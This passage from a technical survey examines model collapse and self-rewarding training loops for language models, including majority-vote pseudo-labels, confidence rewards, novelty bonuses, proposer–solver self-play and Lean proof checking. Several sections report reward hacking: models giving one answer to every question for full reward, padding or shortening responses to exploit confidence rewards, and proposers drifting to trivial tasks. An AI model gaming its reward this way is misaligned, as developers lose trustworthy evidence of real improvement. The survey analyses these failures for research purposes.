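Part of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues examined 28 papers and found eight definitions, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, vanishing variance, the loss of rare cases and the appearance of invented ones. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The original researchers called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said accumulation had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

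The same ambiguity helps explain why *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse while other papers call collapse avoidable. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a stricter standard than either, under which a model has collapsed if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, a model trained on a mixture that is 90% generated could count as collapsed even while its error falls.

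Schaeffer and colleagues expect large models trained on accumulating web data to lose some rare cases, but they don't expect error to increase catastrophically or endlessly. Two of the four researchers also worked on the accumulation paper, so their assessment of it is not independent. The group calculates that trillions of generations could pass before total collapse became noticeable in a simple model with as much data as the web. Rare cases would be lost much earlier, and the calculation gives little indication of when.

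### Variety without truth

Losing variety and losing accuracy are different failures, and fixing one may not fix the other. If a developer resets the bell curve's variance to its original value after every generation, the samples stay as varied as ever, but the mean still drifts. With 100 samples per generation, the mean is typically one standard deviation from its true value after 100 generations.

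*Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection* (Chen, 2025), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports a similar separation in distilgpt2, a small language model that Chen repeatedly fine-tuned on its own continuations of short prompts. When the model generated words partly at random, its text kept some variety, but its perplexity rose sharply. Mixing in 10% real data limited both the loss of variety and the rise in perplexity. Chen also proves that variety can't fall below a certain floor if every round mixes in enough material from a sufficiently varied source. The theorem doesn't guarantee accuracy, because that source can be a uniform distribution, which gives every outcome the same probability and contains no facts.

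Language models can also become less accurate while remaining fluent. *SynthSentry* (2026) starts from this pattern to detect generated text in training data. A model that has learned the wrong opening date for a bridge could repeat it in a thousand differently worded articles. A successor trained on those articles would probably learn the same date, and no measure of variety would reveal the mistake. Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself can also reduce variety, but training on generated text can do so through chance alone.

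## Language models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

Unlike the generative models in the previous section, some language models learn from scored output. The scores come from the models' own answers. People supply a fixed set of questions, usually mathematics problems, without an answer key. Training then repeats four steps.

1. The model writes many responses to a question, with enough randomness that their final answers can differ.
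2. A program extracts the final answers and finds the commonest one.
3. That answer becomes the pseudo-label, which training treats as correct.
4. Each response earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't, and reinforcement learning makes the rewarded responses more likely.

The program counts the votes exactly, but every vote comes from the model. The judge is therefore part of the system it judges.

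### A vote of three

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the right one with probability p. If it answers three times, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). In an idealised version of training, this becomes the model's probability of being right in the next round. If p starts at 60%, it rises to 64.8%, then 71.6%, and on towards 100%, but if it starts at 40%, it falls to 35.2%, then 28.4%, and on towards zero.

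The table follows a set in which 70% of the questions start at 60% and the rest at 40%. Self-agreement is the average share of the three answers that match the vote, which is also the average reward.

| Round | Questions starting at 60% | Questions starting at 40% | Accuracy on the whole set | Self-agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 1 | 64.8% | 35.2% | 55.9% | 77.2% |
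| 2 | 71.6% | 28.4% | 58.6% | 79.6% |
| 4 | 89.9% | 10.1% | 66.0% | 90.9% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 69.9% | 99.8% |

Accuracy rises from 54% to 70% and stops there, because the model already favoured the right answer on 70% of the questions. It used to get each of those questions right three times in five, and now it gets them right every time. But if the model had favoured the right answer on only 30% of the questions, accuracy would have fallen from 46% to 30%. The self-agreement column would be the same in every row, so a developer without an answer key couldn't tell the two cases apart.

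This training concentrates probability on the answers that the model already favoured, a process researchers call sharpening. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove a general version for any number of possible answers. They consider training that maximises the reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the current model. If the pseudo-label stays fixed, the best policy multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). Each real update moves only part of the way to that policy, but the model still ends up always giving the majority answer if the majority never changes and every update raises its probability. The responses that lead to that answer keep their original relative probabilities, so in the theorem training removes other responses without adding new ones.

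More votes don't help with a question the model usually gets wrong. With 64 votes instead of three, the majority would be right about 95% of the time on a question the model answers correctly 60% of the time, and wrong about 95% of the time on one it answers correctly 40% of the time. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) split the error of a vote into noise, which shrinks with more answers, and bias, the chance that the answer the model is most likely to give is wrong. They say that determining the bias generally requires outside supervision.

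### Test-time reinforcement learning

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which a lot of later work builds on. The method trains a model on a test's questions, without their answers, before the model takes the test. For each question, the model writes 64 responses to vote on, and training uses 32 of them.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. These are pass@1 scores, the share of single answers that are correct. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

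Some gains were larger than sharpening each question separately could produce. On one set of competition problems, a smaller model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above that of its initial majority vote. In the vote example, accuracy can't exceed that of the initial vote because each question is treated separately. A real model answers all the questions with the same parameters, so training on one question can change a wrong majority answer on another.

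Part of the improvement may have little to do with mathematics. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% while its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the untrained model may often have been cut off before it reached an answer. Other researchers have found that random rewards also improve some models. A comparison with random rewards would show how much of the gain depends on the votes.

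Zuo and colleagues explain why training works even when the vote is usually wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the pseudo-labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them differed from the wrong pseudo-label too and correctly received no reward, which the researchers call a "lucky hit".

The 92% is weak evidence that the vote picks the right answers, because most rewards can be correct even when it picks a wrong one. Suppose that of 64 responses, 10 give the same wrong answer, four give the right one, and the other 50 give scattered wrong answers. The vote picks the answer shared by the 10, so the 50 scattered responses correctly get a reward of 0, and 78% of the rewards are correct. But every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer, and training makes that answer more likely. On AIME 2024, the model initially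 got about 87% of its answers wrong, so giving every response a reward of 0 would have been about 87% accurate, but the model would have learned nothing from it.

The method also helped less on harder problems. When the researchers trained the smaller model separately on each of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, the gain fell from 45 points on the easiest to 17 on the hardest. They attribute the drop to the model's lack of prior knowledge, which is what one would expect from sharpening.

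Later methods often keep the vote but use it more cautiously. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a pseudo-label only when the consensus is strong, and also labels some answers as wrong. *MS-TTRL* (2026) notes that most variants still rely on how often an answer appears.

### Full marks for the same answer to everything

Training for longer on a larger set can end much worse than the vote example does. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote on three sets of problems and compared it with the same model trained on the true answers. The sets were 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 from past AIME competitions, and DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398. The researchers tested the models on competition problems outside these sets.

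At its peak, the self-trained model was about twice as accurate as the untrained one, whichever dataset it had trained on. On MATH and AIME, it matched the peak accuracy of the model trained on true answers. On DAPO, it improved as quickly as that model at first and peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, at about 75% of that model's final accuracy. Its accuracy then collapsed while its reward jumped. The model trained on true answers kept slowly improving. The self-trained model's accuracy collapsed in a similar way when it trained on MATH for more than two passes through the data.

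After the collapse, the model wrote a string of nearly random tokens and then the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This behaviour earns full reward because the model's answers always agree. Shafayat and colleagues point out that it is therefore optimal under this reward.

The vote example doesn't predict this. In that example, the votes on each question converge on that question's most common answer, so accuracy levels off at 70%. One answer can take over every question only if something links the questions, and the shared parameters can do that. When the researchers trained on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model settled on one answer per problem for nearly all of them, but accuracy stayed high. They suggest that with so few questions the votes soon become unanimous, which leaves training nothing to reinforce.

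They tried three ways to prevent the collapse.

- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test set, so true answers to 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, were enough to choose when to stop. Those answers are an outside check.
- **Fixed pseudo-labels.** The untrained model voted once on every question, and training kept those votes as labels. This was stable and performed about as well as updating the votes. A single answer to everything no longer earns full reward, because the stored labels differ between questions.
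- **Easier questions.** Training on the third of DAPO with the strongest initial agreement avoided the collapse through three passes, and accuracy approached that of training on all of DAPO with true answers. Choosing these questions required no answer key.

### Rewarding confidence directly

A loop can also reward the model's confidence instead of using a vote, for instance by giving a higher reward to responses whose words had higher probability under the model. He et al. compared majority voting with four such confidence rewards, using a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with DAPO. Every method raised accuracy at first and then lowered it. Even with the most stable settings they found, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

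The failures differed because the model could exploit each reward in a different way. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a response favours short responses, since every extra token lowers the product, and the model's answers became too brief. Averaging confidence over the tokens removes that advantage, but repeated text is easy to predict, so the model padded its responses with repetition. Voting depends only on the final answer, so neither brevity nor repetition raises the reward, and accuracy declined more slowly.

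He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. For 22 of them, training only made the model surer of the answer it already preferred. Two problems went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In another test, they trained the model on six problems where the highest-scoring response was mostly wrong, and two problems outside that set went from wrong to right. Training on wrong answers can therefore still improve answers to other problems. But the same two problems had also gone from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly, so they may have been unusually easy to correct.

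### EVOL-RL adds a reward for novelty

Sharpening also reduces the number of different solutions a model produces. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with pass@16, the share of problems for which at least one of 16 answers is right. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 by pass@1 and 32.4% by pass@16. After TTRL training on the same problems, it scored 16.7% by both measures, which is consistent with always solving the same five of the 30 problems and never solving the other 25.

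Their method, EVOL-RL, keeps the vote and adds a reward for novelty. A separate program converts the reasoning in each response into a list of numbers, so that similar reasoning gives similar lists. The less a response resembles the others, the more novel it is considered. Responses with the majority answer earn between 0.5 and 1, depending on their novelty, and those with any other valid answer earn between −1 and −0.5.

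EVOL-RL also rewards the model for keeping its word choice varied, and it loosens a limit on how far training can raise the probability of a rare but highly rewarded response. The table shows how models trained without labels on AIME 2024 scored on AIME 2025, which none of them trained on.

| Qwen3-4B-Base | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.5% | 30.0% |
| TTRL | 4.6% | 18.5% |
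| EVOL-RL | 17.1% | 42.0% |
| EVOL-RL without the novelty reward | 15.9% | 37.4% |
| EVOL-RL without the variety bonus | 6.6% | 27.8% |
| EVOL-RL without the looser limit | 8.1% | 31.1% |
| EVOL-RL with the novelty reward only | 9.2% | 32.2% |

TTRL left the model worse than before training on both measures, so the gap between 4.6% and 17.1% is partly due to TTRL's unusually poor result. Most of EVOL-RL's improvement here came from the two supporting components, since removing the novelty reward lowered pass@1 by only 1.2 points and pass@16 by 4.6. The novelty reward mattered more after training on MATH-500, where removing it lowered pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 43.2% to 27.0%.

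### What a novelty reward can and cannot repair

EVOL-RL's reward still ranks every response with the majority answer above every response without it. If the majority is wrong, even the most original correct response earns only −0.5, while the least original response with the majority answer earns 0.5. The novelty reward doesn't measure correctness, so an unusual mistake also counts as novel. Zhou and colleagues prove that a small reward for variety keeps every correct way of reasoning in use, but the proof assumes a reward that already identifies correct answers.

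Rewarding novelty can keep a correct minority answer from disappearing. Zhou and colleagues looked at questions on which the majority answer was wrong and counted how often at least one other response was right. Between steps 40 and 105 of training on MATH-500, this share fell from 45% to 38% with TTRL and rose from 45% to 56% with EVOL-RL. Practice on other questions may eventually make the right answer the majority, and a person or program with an outside check can pick it out, but only if it still appears among the responses.

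Softening the reward also slows sharpening without reversing it. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Self-Evolution of MLLMs via Continuous Softened Retracing reSampling* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a reward equal to an answer's share of the responses, instead of an all-or-nothing reward. With β = 1 and two answers at 60% and 40%, an ideal update multiplies the odds of the leading answer by 2.72 under the all-or-nothing reward and by 1.22 under the softer one. The full method, which also restarts the model from partway through its solutions, scored about 1.5 to 3.3 points higher than majority voting on four tests of mathematics with images.

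### Predicting when collapse begins

He and colleagues found that the timing of collapse depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched its accuracy. They propose using the number of steps before collapse as a quick estimate of how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning. Some training settings also changed the timing considerably, so comparing models this way would require keeping those settings fixed.

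Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, uses the number of training questions to predict collapse. Ding started from a puzzling result in experiments by He and colleagues, where training was stable with 128 questions or fewer but collapsed with 512 or more. In Ding's model, each question has two possible answers, such as yes and no, and is put to a vote of three answers. Each question has its own adjustable number, and all the questions share another that pushes every answer towards yes or towards no.

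If half the questions lean each way, their pushes on the shared number cancel out at first. Chance then tips it slightly, say towards yes. More votes now come out yes, and training pushes the shared number further in that direction. Meanwhile, each question is sharpening towards its own favourite, and once that favourite passes about 79%, the question starts to resist the shared push. With more questions, each one gets a smaller share of the training and takes longer to reach that point, while the shared number grows as fast as before. Above a critical number of questions, one answer takes over:

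N ≈ 2.6 / (λ² × ln[0.096/F]), where F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

Here p is the initial probability of each question's favoured answer, λ (lambda) is the strength of the shared push, and 2.6 is a constant that Ding fitted to simulations. F is also how much p grows in one round of the vote example, and its largest value is 0.096. If λ is 0.1, questions that start at 60% collapse when there are more than about 370 of them. For questions that start at 70%, the threshold is about 1,900. Questions that start above 79% never collapse. This would help explain why Shafayat and colleagues avoided the collapse by choosing fewer questions with stronger initial agreement.

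Ding then trained a small neural network to say which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. A version built without any shared push never collapsed, and restoring the push made it collapse, which is good evidence for the mechanism. The numerical forecasts ranked runs by risk fairly accurately, but they predicted the outcome correctly in only 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. In one set of 42 runs with a predicted risk of almost zero, 17 collapsed.

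A bonus for answering yes and no equally often kept the network from giving the same answer to everything. But the network then settled into giving confident, evenly balanced answers that were unrelated to the sums, and its accuracy still fell to chance.

*The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) looks at single questions instead, and treats training as a race between the leading answers, in which one wins early. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports that a collapsed model needed more encouragement to explore to recover than it would have needed to avoid collapsing. If this holds more widely, developers need to act before accuracy falls, because restoring the earlier settings afterwards may not be enough.

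*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a rule that warned of collapse in a related setting, where agents earned rewards for predicting what would happen next. The rule raises an alarm when an agent's predictions are nearly perfect, its choices have become less random and its attempts run close to the maximum length. It flagged three new collapses 73, 53 and 13 steps in advance, with at most one false alarm in 11 healthy runs. The researchers had also predicted that weaker models would collapse sooner, but the 8-billion-parameter model collapsed before the 4-billion-parameter one.

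## Language models that set and mark their own questions

Majority-vote training still needs people to write the questions, but a proposer–solver system writes its own. A language model writes questions as the proposer, and the same model or a copy of it attempts them as the solver. Training updates both roles and rewards the proposer for questions of suitable difficulty, so the questions should get harder as the solver improves, unlike those in a fixed set. Each question also needs an answer key, and these systems differ mainly in where the key comes from.

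### A Python interpreter supplies the key

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single model in both roles on short computer programs. Each task consists of a program, an input, and the resulting output, with one part missing. The solver predicts the output (deduction), finds an input that would give the output (abduction), or writes a program that fits examples of inputs and outputs (induction).

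For example, the proposer might write a program that removes repeats from a list and sorts what remains, together with the input 3, 1, 3. The Python interpreter runs the program and records the output 1, 3, so the recorded answer is right even if the model misunderstands its own program. The solver earns a reward of 1 only if its prediction matches that answer.

The solver attempts each task several times. The proposer's reward for the task is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed, or 0 if every attempt fails.

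Zhao and colleagues write that this favours tasks of moderate difficulty. Strictly, the formula gives most to a task that the solver gets right just once. With eight attempts, one success earns the proposer 0.875 and four successes earn 0.5. But a task that hard will often defeat all eight attempts and earn nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected reward is

1 − p − (1 − p)⁸,

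which is highest when p is about 26%. The proposer therefore does best with tasks that the solver usually fails.

After practising only on programs, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters gained 10.9 points on mathematics benchmarks, and a coding model of the same size gained 15.2. The benchmarks' answer keys are independent of the loop. The "zero data" in the paper's title refers only to the self-play stage, since both models had already learned from large amounts of human text and code.

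A question can have a correct answer key and still be useless for training. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, point to a failure that the Absolute Zero team reported, in which the proposer drifted towards trivial problems, such as a program that returns its input unchanged. Python marks these perfectly, but the solver learns nothing from them. The proposer earns no reward for a task that the solver always gets right, which should discourage such problems. But it loses a full point for an invalid proposal, so a trivial program may be a safe fallback.

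Liu, Qi and colleagues also ran this kind of loop and estimated how much structure a model of limited size could learn from each round's tasks. The estimate fluctuated sharply instead of rising, while the solver got worse and the proposer's problems became repetitive. The experiment was small, and the researchers acknowledge that few others have tested their measure.

### A vote supplies the key

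An interpreter can mark only tasks about programs. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the solver's majority vote instead, so the proposer can ask questions in ordinary language. The proposer and solver start as two copies of one model and take turns training.

If a is the share of answers that match the vote, the proposer's reward is

1 − 2|a − ½|,

minus a penalty for repeating questions. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, set this formula beside the one from Absolute Zero, and the two favour quite different questions. The table leaves out the penalties.

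| Answers that match the key, out of eight | Proposer's reward in Absolute Zero | Proposer's reward in R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

R-Zero gives its proposer the highest reward for questions where half of the solver's answers match the majority vote. But the vote is usually most reliable when nearly all the answers match, and the proposer gets almost no reward for those questions.

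Suppose a question has two plausible answers. If the solver gives the right one 90% of the time, the vote will nearly always pick it, and the proposer's reward is about 0.2. If the solver gives each answer half the time, the vote is equally likely to pick either, and the reward is 1. The reward is 0.6 whether 70% of the answers are correct or 70% share a mistake.

The proposer can also earn full reward for a flawed question that has no single right answer, for example when the wording allows two readings and the solver's answers split evenly between them.

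When half of the model's attempts agree on an answer, that is less worrying if the other answers are scattered, because the correct answer may then be the only one that many attempts share. Some labels are therefore still useful despite the conflict, and how much damage it does has to be measured.

### What happened over R-Zero's rounds

Huang and colleagues measured the accuracy of the pseudo-labels by comparing them with a much stronger model's answers. According to VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling*, 79% of the labels were right in the first round and 63% by the third, so by then training was rewarding wrong answers on more than a third of the questions. These figures are estimates, because the stronger model also makes mistakes, probably more on harder questions. The project page for *R-Zero* calls the labels reliable, but Huang acknowledged to VentureBeat that their declining accuracy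 is a fundamental problem for this kind of training.

Benchmark scores rose at first despite the errors. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) reran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters. The model's average score on tests with checkable answers rose from 44.9 to a peak of 49.6 in the second round, then declined. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the decline starts after three or four rounds. Liu, Qi and colleagues note the same early peak in Dr. Zero, a related system for agents that search for information.

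A similar pattern appears when people supply the questions. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports that repeated training on pseudo-labels raised a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's score from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third round. Further rounds added little or made the model worse.

Falling label accuracy may not be the only cause in R-Zero, because the questions changed as well. Yu, Liang and colleagues tracked how varied the questions' wording was, using a score that counts distinct word pairs. The score dropped from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps, then recovered, but only as the questions became extremely long, and longer text contains more distinct word pairs. The questions also became harder for an untrained model to answer. The researchers attribute this difficulty to length, not deeper reasoning, although they didn't test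 that by shortening the questions.

The solver's own reward is a poor measure of its progress. The proposer keeps searching for questions on which the solver's answers disagree, so the questions get harder as the solver improves, which lowers its reward again. In a later system by Yu, Liang and colleagues, the solver's reward dropped sharply with each new batch of questions, even though the solver was getting better on benchmarks.

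### Documents supply the key

In SPICE, one model acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer receives a passage from a collection of 20,000 web documents and writes a question with an answer taken from the passage. The solver then answers the question without seeing the passage. The loop is no longer closed, because the documents may contain information that the model doesn't have.

Source documents don't make the answer key fully independent of the model, because the model decides what a passage implies, and this matters more as questions move beyond looking things up. In one example, the passage gives the diameters of the Sun and Moon and the Earth's distance from the Sun. Early in training, the proposer asked for the Moon's diameter, which it could copy from the text. Later, it asked for the distance to a star as wide as the Sun that an alien moon, the same size as ours and orbiting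 at 374,000 kilometres, exactly covers. The key was 149.6 million kilometres, the passage's figure for the real Sun. This is approximately right, since 374,000 × 1,391,000 / 3,475 is about 149.7 million. But the passage never mentions the alien system, so the key depended on the proposer's reasoning as well as the text.

A fixed version of the solver answered 55% of an earlier proposer's questions correctly and 35% of a later one's. Liu, Jin and colleagues conclude that the questions became harder, but a growing share of wrong answer keys would also lower the pass rate. An independent check of the keys would distinguish between the two explanations.

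Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 35.8 on 11 benchmarks before training, 40.7 after self-play without documents and 43.9 after self-play with them. (The main results give 44.9 for the full method.) Self-play without documents therefore produced more than half of the gain.

The gains also depended on the subject of the documents. Training with mathematical documents alone raised the model's average score by about 13 points in mathematics and two in general reasoning. Training with general documents alone raised it by about four points in mathematics and nine in general reasoning. The model improved mostly in the areas its outside documents covered, as Schaul's coverage condition would suggest.

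How SPICE rewarded the proposer mattered about as much as the documents. Its reward is

exp[−(v − 0.25)²/0.02], where v = s(1 − s).

SPICE's reward, like R-Zero's, is highest when the solver succeeds half the time, but it falls more slowly at first as the success rate moves away from 50%. A question with a 25% or 75% success rate gets a reward of 0.82, compared with 0.5 in R-Zero. In otherwise identical training, SPICE averaged 44.9 with its own reward, 43.6 with R-Zero's and 40.7 with Absolute Zero's. Absolute Zero's reward is higher for harder questions, which may work better with an exact judge than with one that sometimes has the wrong answer key. Questions with a wrong key also have low success rates, so Absolute Zero's reward could be high for them too.

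The paper's comparison of SPICE with rival methods needs independent confirmation. It reports scores on 11 benchmarks for each of four models. In 19 of these 44 cases, SPICE's score matches the best of the other scores to one decimal place, including on benchmarks with thousands of questions. Such ties should be much rarer.

### A few thousand human examples

R-Few, by Yu, Liang and colleagues, keeps R-Zero's voting and difficulty reward but adds examples from WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers gathered from the web. The proposer sees zero to five of these examples each time it writes a question. The solver trains on questions from both WebInstruct and the proposer, using only those it answers correctly between 30% and 70% of the time.

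The table gives averages over nine benchmarks. General-Reasoner is a model trained on the whole of WebInstruct.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, about 2,300 examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, about 11,600 examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, 232,000 examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

Some of these differences are not much larger than the variation between runs. When the SPICE team also trained the smaller model with R-Zero, it averaged 46.6 on the same nine benchmarks instead of 48.2. That 1.6-point gap is nearly as large as the smaller model's gain from 2,300 examples. The larger model's three-point gain is more convincing because the two teams' R-Zero averages for that model agree.

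The experiment doesn't show how the examples helped. They may have steered the proposer towards better questions, or the solver may have learned from the examples' answers, which training weighted more heavily than the pseudo-labels. The questions did stay varied and similar in length throughout training, unlike R-Zero's. The self-made questions also contributed something that the examples didn't, since the larger model's mathematics average fell from 71.0 to 68.0 when the researchers stopped training the proposer but kept the human examples.

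### Training the judge as well

J-Zero extends the loop to requests that have no single right answer, such as writing a resignation email. A separate judge model scores each response between 0 and 1. In every round, the proposer learns to write requests on which the solver scores badly, because its reward is 1 minus the solver's average score, with penalties for repetition and bad formatting. The solver learns to score well on these requests, but it trains only on those where its scores vary most, since the proposer's reward would also favor impossible requests.

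J-Zero trains the judge as well as the solver, because a fixed judge can stop being useful once the solver has learned everything the judge can distinguish. Chu and colleagues train the judge on pairs of responses in which one should be better because of how the system produced it. Training it on its own verdicts instead would reinforce its biases.

- **Solver against proposer.** Both respond to the same request, and the judge learns to prefer the solver's response, since only the solver has practised responding.
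- **Several steps against one.** The proposer splits a request into smaller tasks, the solver does each of them, and the proposer combines the results. The judge learns to prefer this response to one that the solver wrote in a single attempt.

These labels depend on assumptions about the other two models, not on the judge's opinion. Chu and colleagues tested the assumptions by asking Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model from outside the loop, which response was better. In the first round, its choices matched 87.9% of the labels that favoured the solver but only 21.1% of those that favoured the response built in steps. J-Zero trains on equal numbers of each, so only about 55% of the first round's labels matched the outside model's choices, little better than chance. Agreement on labels favouring the response built in steps passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70% to 80%, while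 agreement on labels favouring the solver fell to about 66%.

Even with these labels, the judge improved over ten rounds on RM-Bench, a test of preference judgments that is independent of the loop. Its accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.0% overall, and from 85.1% to 89.9% on the hardest pairs, where the worse response has the more polished style. This is the best evidence that the judge learned something about quality and didn't just adapt to the solver's habits.

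### How much J-Zero gained, and from what

The judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, a published model that its developers had already trained to predict preferences, so the phrase "from Zero Data" in the paper's title does not account for that earlier training. Chu and colleagues also ran the loop with this judge frozen, which shows how much of the gain came from outside the loop.

| Qwen3-4B-Base | Tests with checkable answers | Open-ended tests |
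|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

With a frozen judge, J-Zero achieved about 80% of its full gain on checkable tests and 60% on open-ended ones. Training the judge added the rest. The two versions performed similarly for three rounds, then the frozen-judge version levelled off while the full system kept improving through the tenth.

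The open-ended scores are less reliable than the checkable ones because they come from other language models' judgments instead of answer keys or fixed rules. About two-thirds of the open-ended gain comes from AlpacaEval, where a Qwen model compared the solver's responses with those of an older GPT-4 model. The solver's length-adjusted win rate there rose from 6.2% to 28.6%.

Different model judges can favour the same superficial features. Yu, Mou and colleagues tested nine models on 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or tone could mislead. The models chose the better response 36% to 54% of the time without explicit criteria, and 64% to 84% with them. The comparisons were deliberately difficult, so judges should do better on ordinary ones. But a solver trained against one judge may learn a style that also earns high scores from another, and human ratings would test for this.

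Chu and colleagues also used the benchmarks to decide when to stop training. They stopped each method once its average score on either kind of test began to fall, and reported the version just before the decline. Treating every method the same way makes the comparison fairer, but the reported scores may be slightly too high. It was also people and outside tests that determined when the loop had stopped working.

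Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved much less, gaining only 1.9 points on checkable tests and 0.35 on open-ended ones. Its developers had already trained it to follow instructions, whereas the Qwen base models had no such training, so ordinary instruction training might also produce some of the large gains seen on Qwen.

The way researchers test an untrained model also affects the size of the measured gain. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 72.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the SPICE paper and 87.0% in the J-Zero paper. After R-Zero training, it scored 90.5% and 92.3%, respectively. The gain from R-Zero was therefore about 18 points in the SPICE paper and about five in the J-Zero paper. The difference probably comes from how each team prompted the model or read its answers, and at least some of the larger gain is unlikely to be new mathematical skill.

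### A proof checker as judge

Formal mathematics offers a stricter judge than any of these. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough that a small program, called the kernel, can check each step against the rules of logic. The kernel rejects an invalid proof no matter how convincing it looks. It can also check a proof that covers infinitely many cases, whereas an interpreter only shows what a program does on the inputs it is given.

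Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which the company described in *Nature* in 2025, uses Lean to check proofs in a training loop modelled on AlphaZero. A language model first translated existing mathematics problems into millions of formal statements. AlphaProof searched for proofs or disproofs of these statements and learned from those that Lean's kernel accepted. For the hardest problems, it also makes its own exercises by generating a great many variants, such as simpler or more general versions. It learns from the variants it can prove or disprove before returning to the original problem.

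At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest problem of the contest. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. The system took up to three days on a problem, while contestants have nine hours for all six.

The kernel checks whether a proof establishes the statement as written, but not whether the statement means what its author intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. An author might expect a − b + b = a to hold for all natural numbers, but when a = 3 and b = 5 the left side is 5. Any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions, so a model that mistranslates a difficult problem into a statement with such assumptions can earn full reward for a trivial proof.

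Such a mistake does less harm to training than a wrong pseudo-label. A proof of an unintended statement is still valid, so AlphaProof doesn't learn to make invalid arguments from it, although it may waste time on an easy exercise. The mistake becomes serious when someone relies on the proof to answer the original question.

The kernel also doesn't measure whether a theorem is worth proving. It accepts a proof of 1,000,001 + 1 = 1,000,002 just as it accepts a proof that mathematicians have sought for a century. A system rewarded just for proving new theorems could produce trivial ones forever. AlphaProof largely avoids this by starting from problems that people found interesting, and the variants it generates stay close to a problem that someone wants solved.

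### The cost of each self-made part

When something other than the model supplies the correct answers, the main drawback of self-made questions is their limited range. Yu, Mou and colleagues had several models write 1,000 requests each without any examples, then estimated how many distinct kinds of request each set contained. The two most varied sets, from DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.5, scored 12.0 and 11.1. When the researchers used a pool of 175 existing instructions as examples, the best prompting method scored 29.1. A small amount of outside material can therefore widen the range considerably, though the test did not measure what a solver would learn from the requests.

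Answer keys that a model makes itself are riskier, and the risk grows as the proposer finds questions on which the solver's answers disagree. Even so, exact keys haven't yet produced much better models. In the SPICE team's runs, Absolute Zero, which uses an exact key, beat R-Zero, which makes its own, by 1.2, 0.2 and 1.4 points on three models and lost by 0.5 on the fourth. The two methods also differed in subject, since Absolute Zero practised only on programs. Over a limited amount of training, an accurate key for a narrow subject improved the models about as much as an unreliable key for a broad one. Longer training should favour the accurate key if wrong labels are what end R-Zero's progress, but only if the proposer also keeps finding useful programs to ask about.

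J-Zero suggests that a system can partly improve its own judge. But its judge started with preferences learned elsewhere, and many of its early training examples were wrong. Without outside benchmarks, its developers would have had no reliable way to know whether ten rounds had helped or when to stop.

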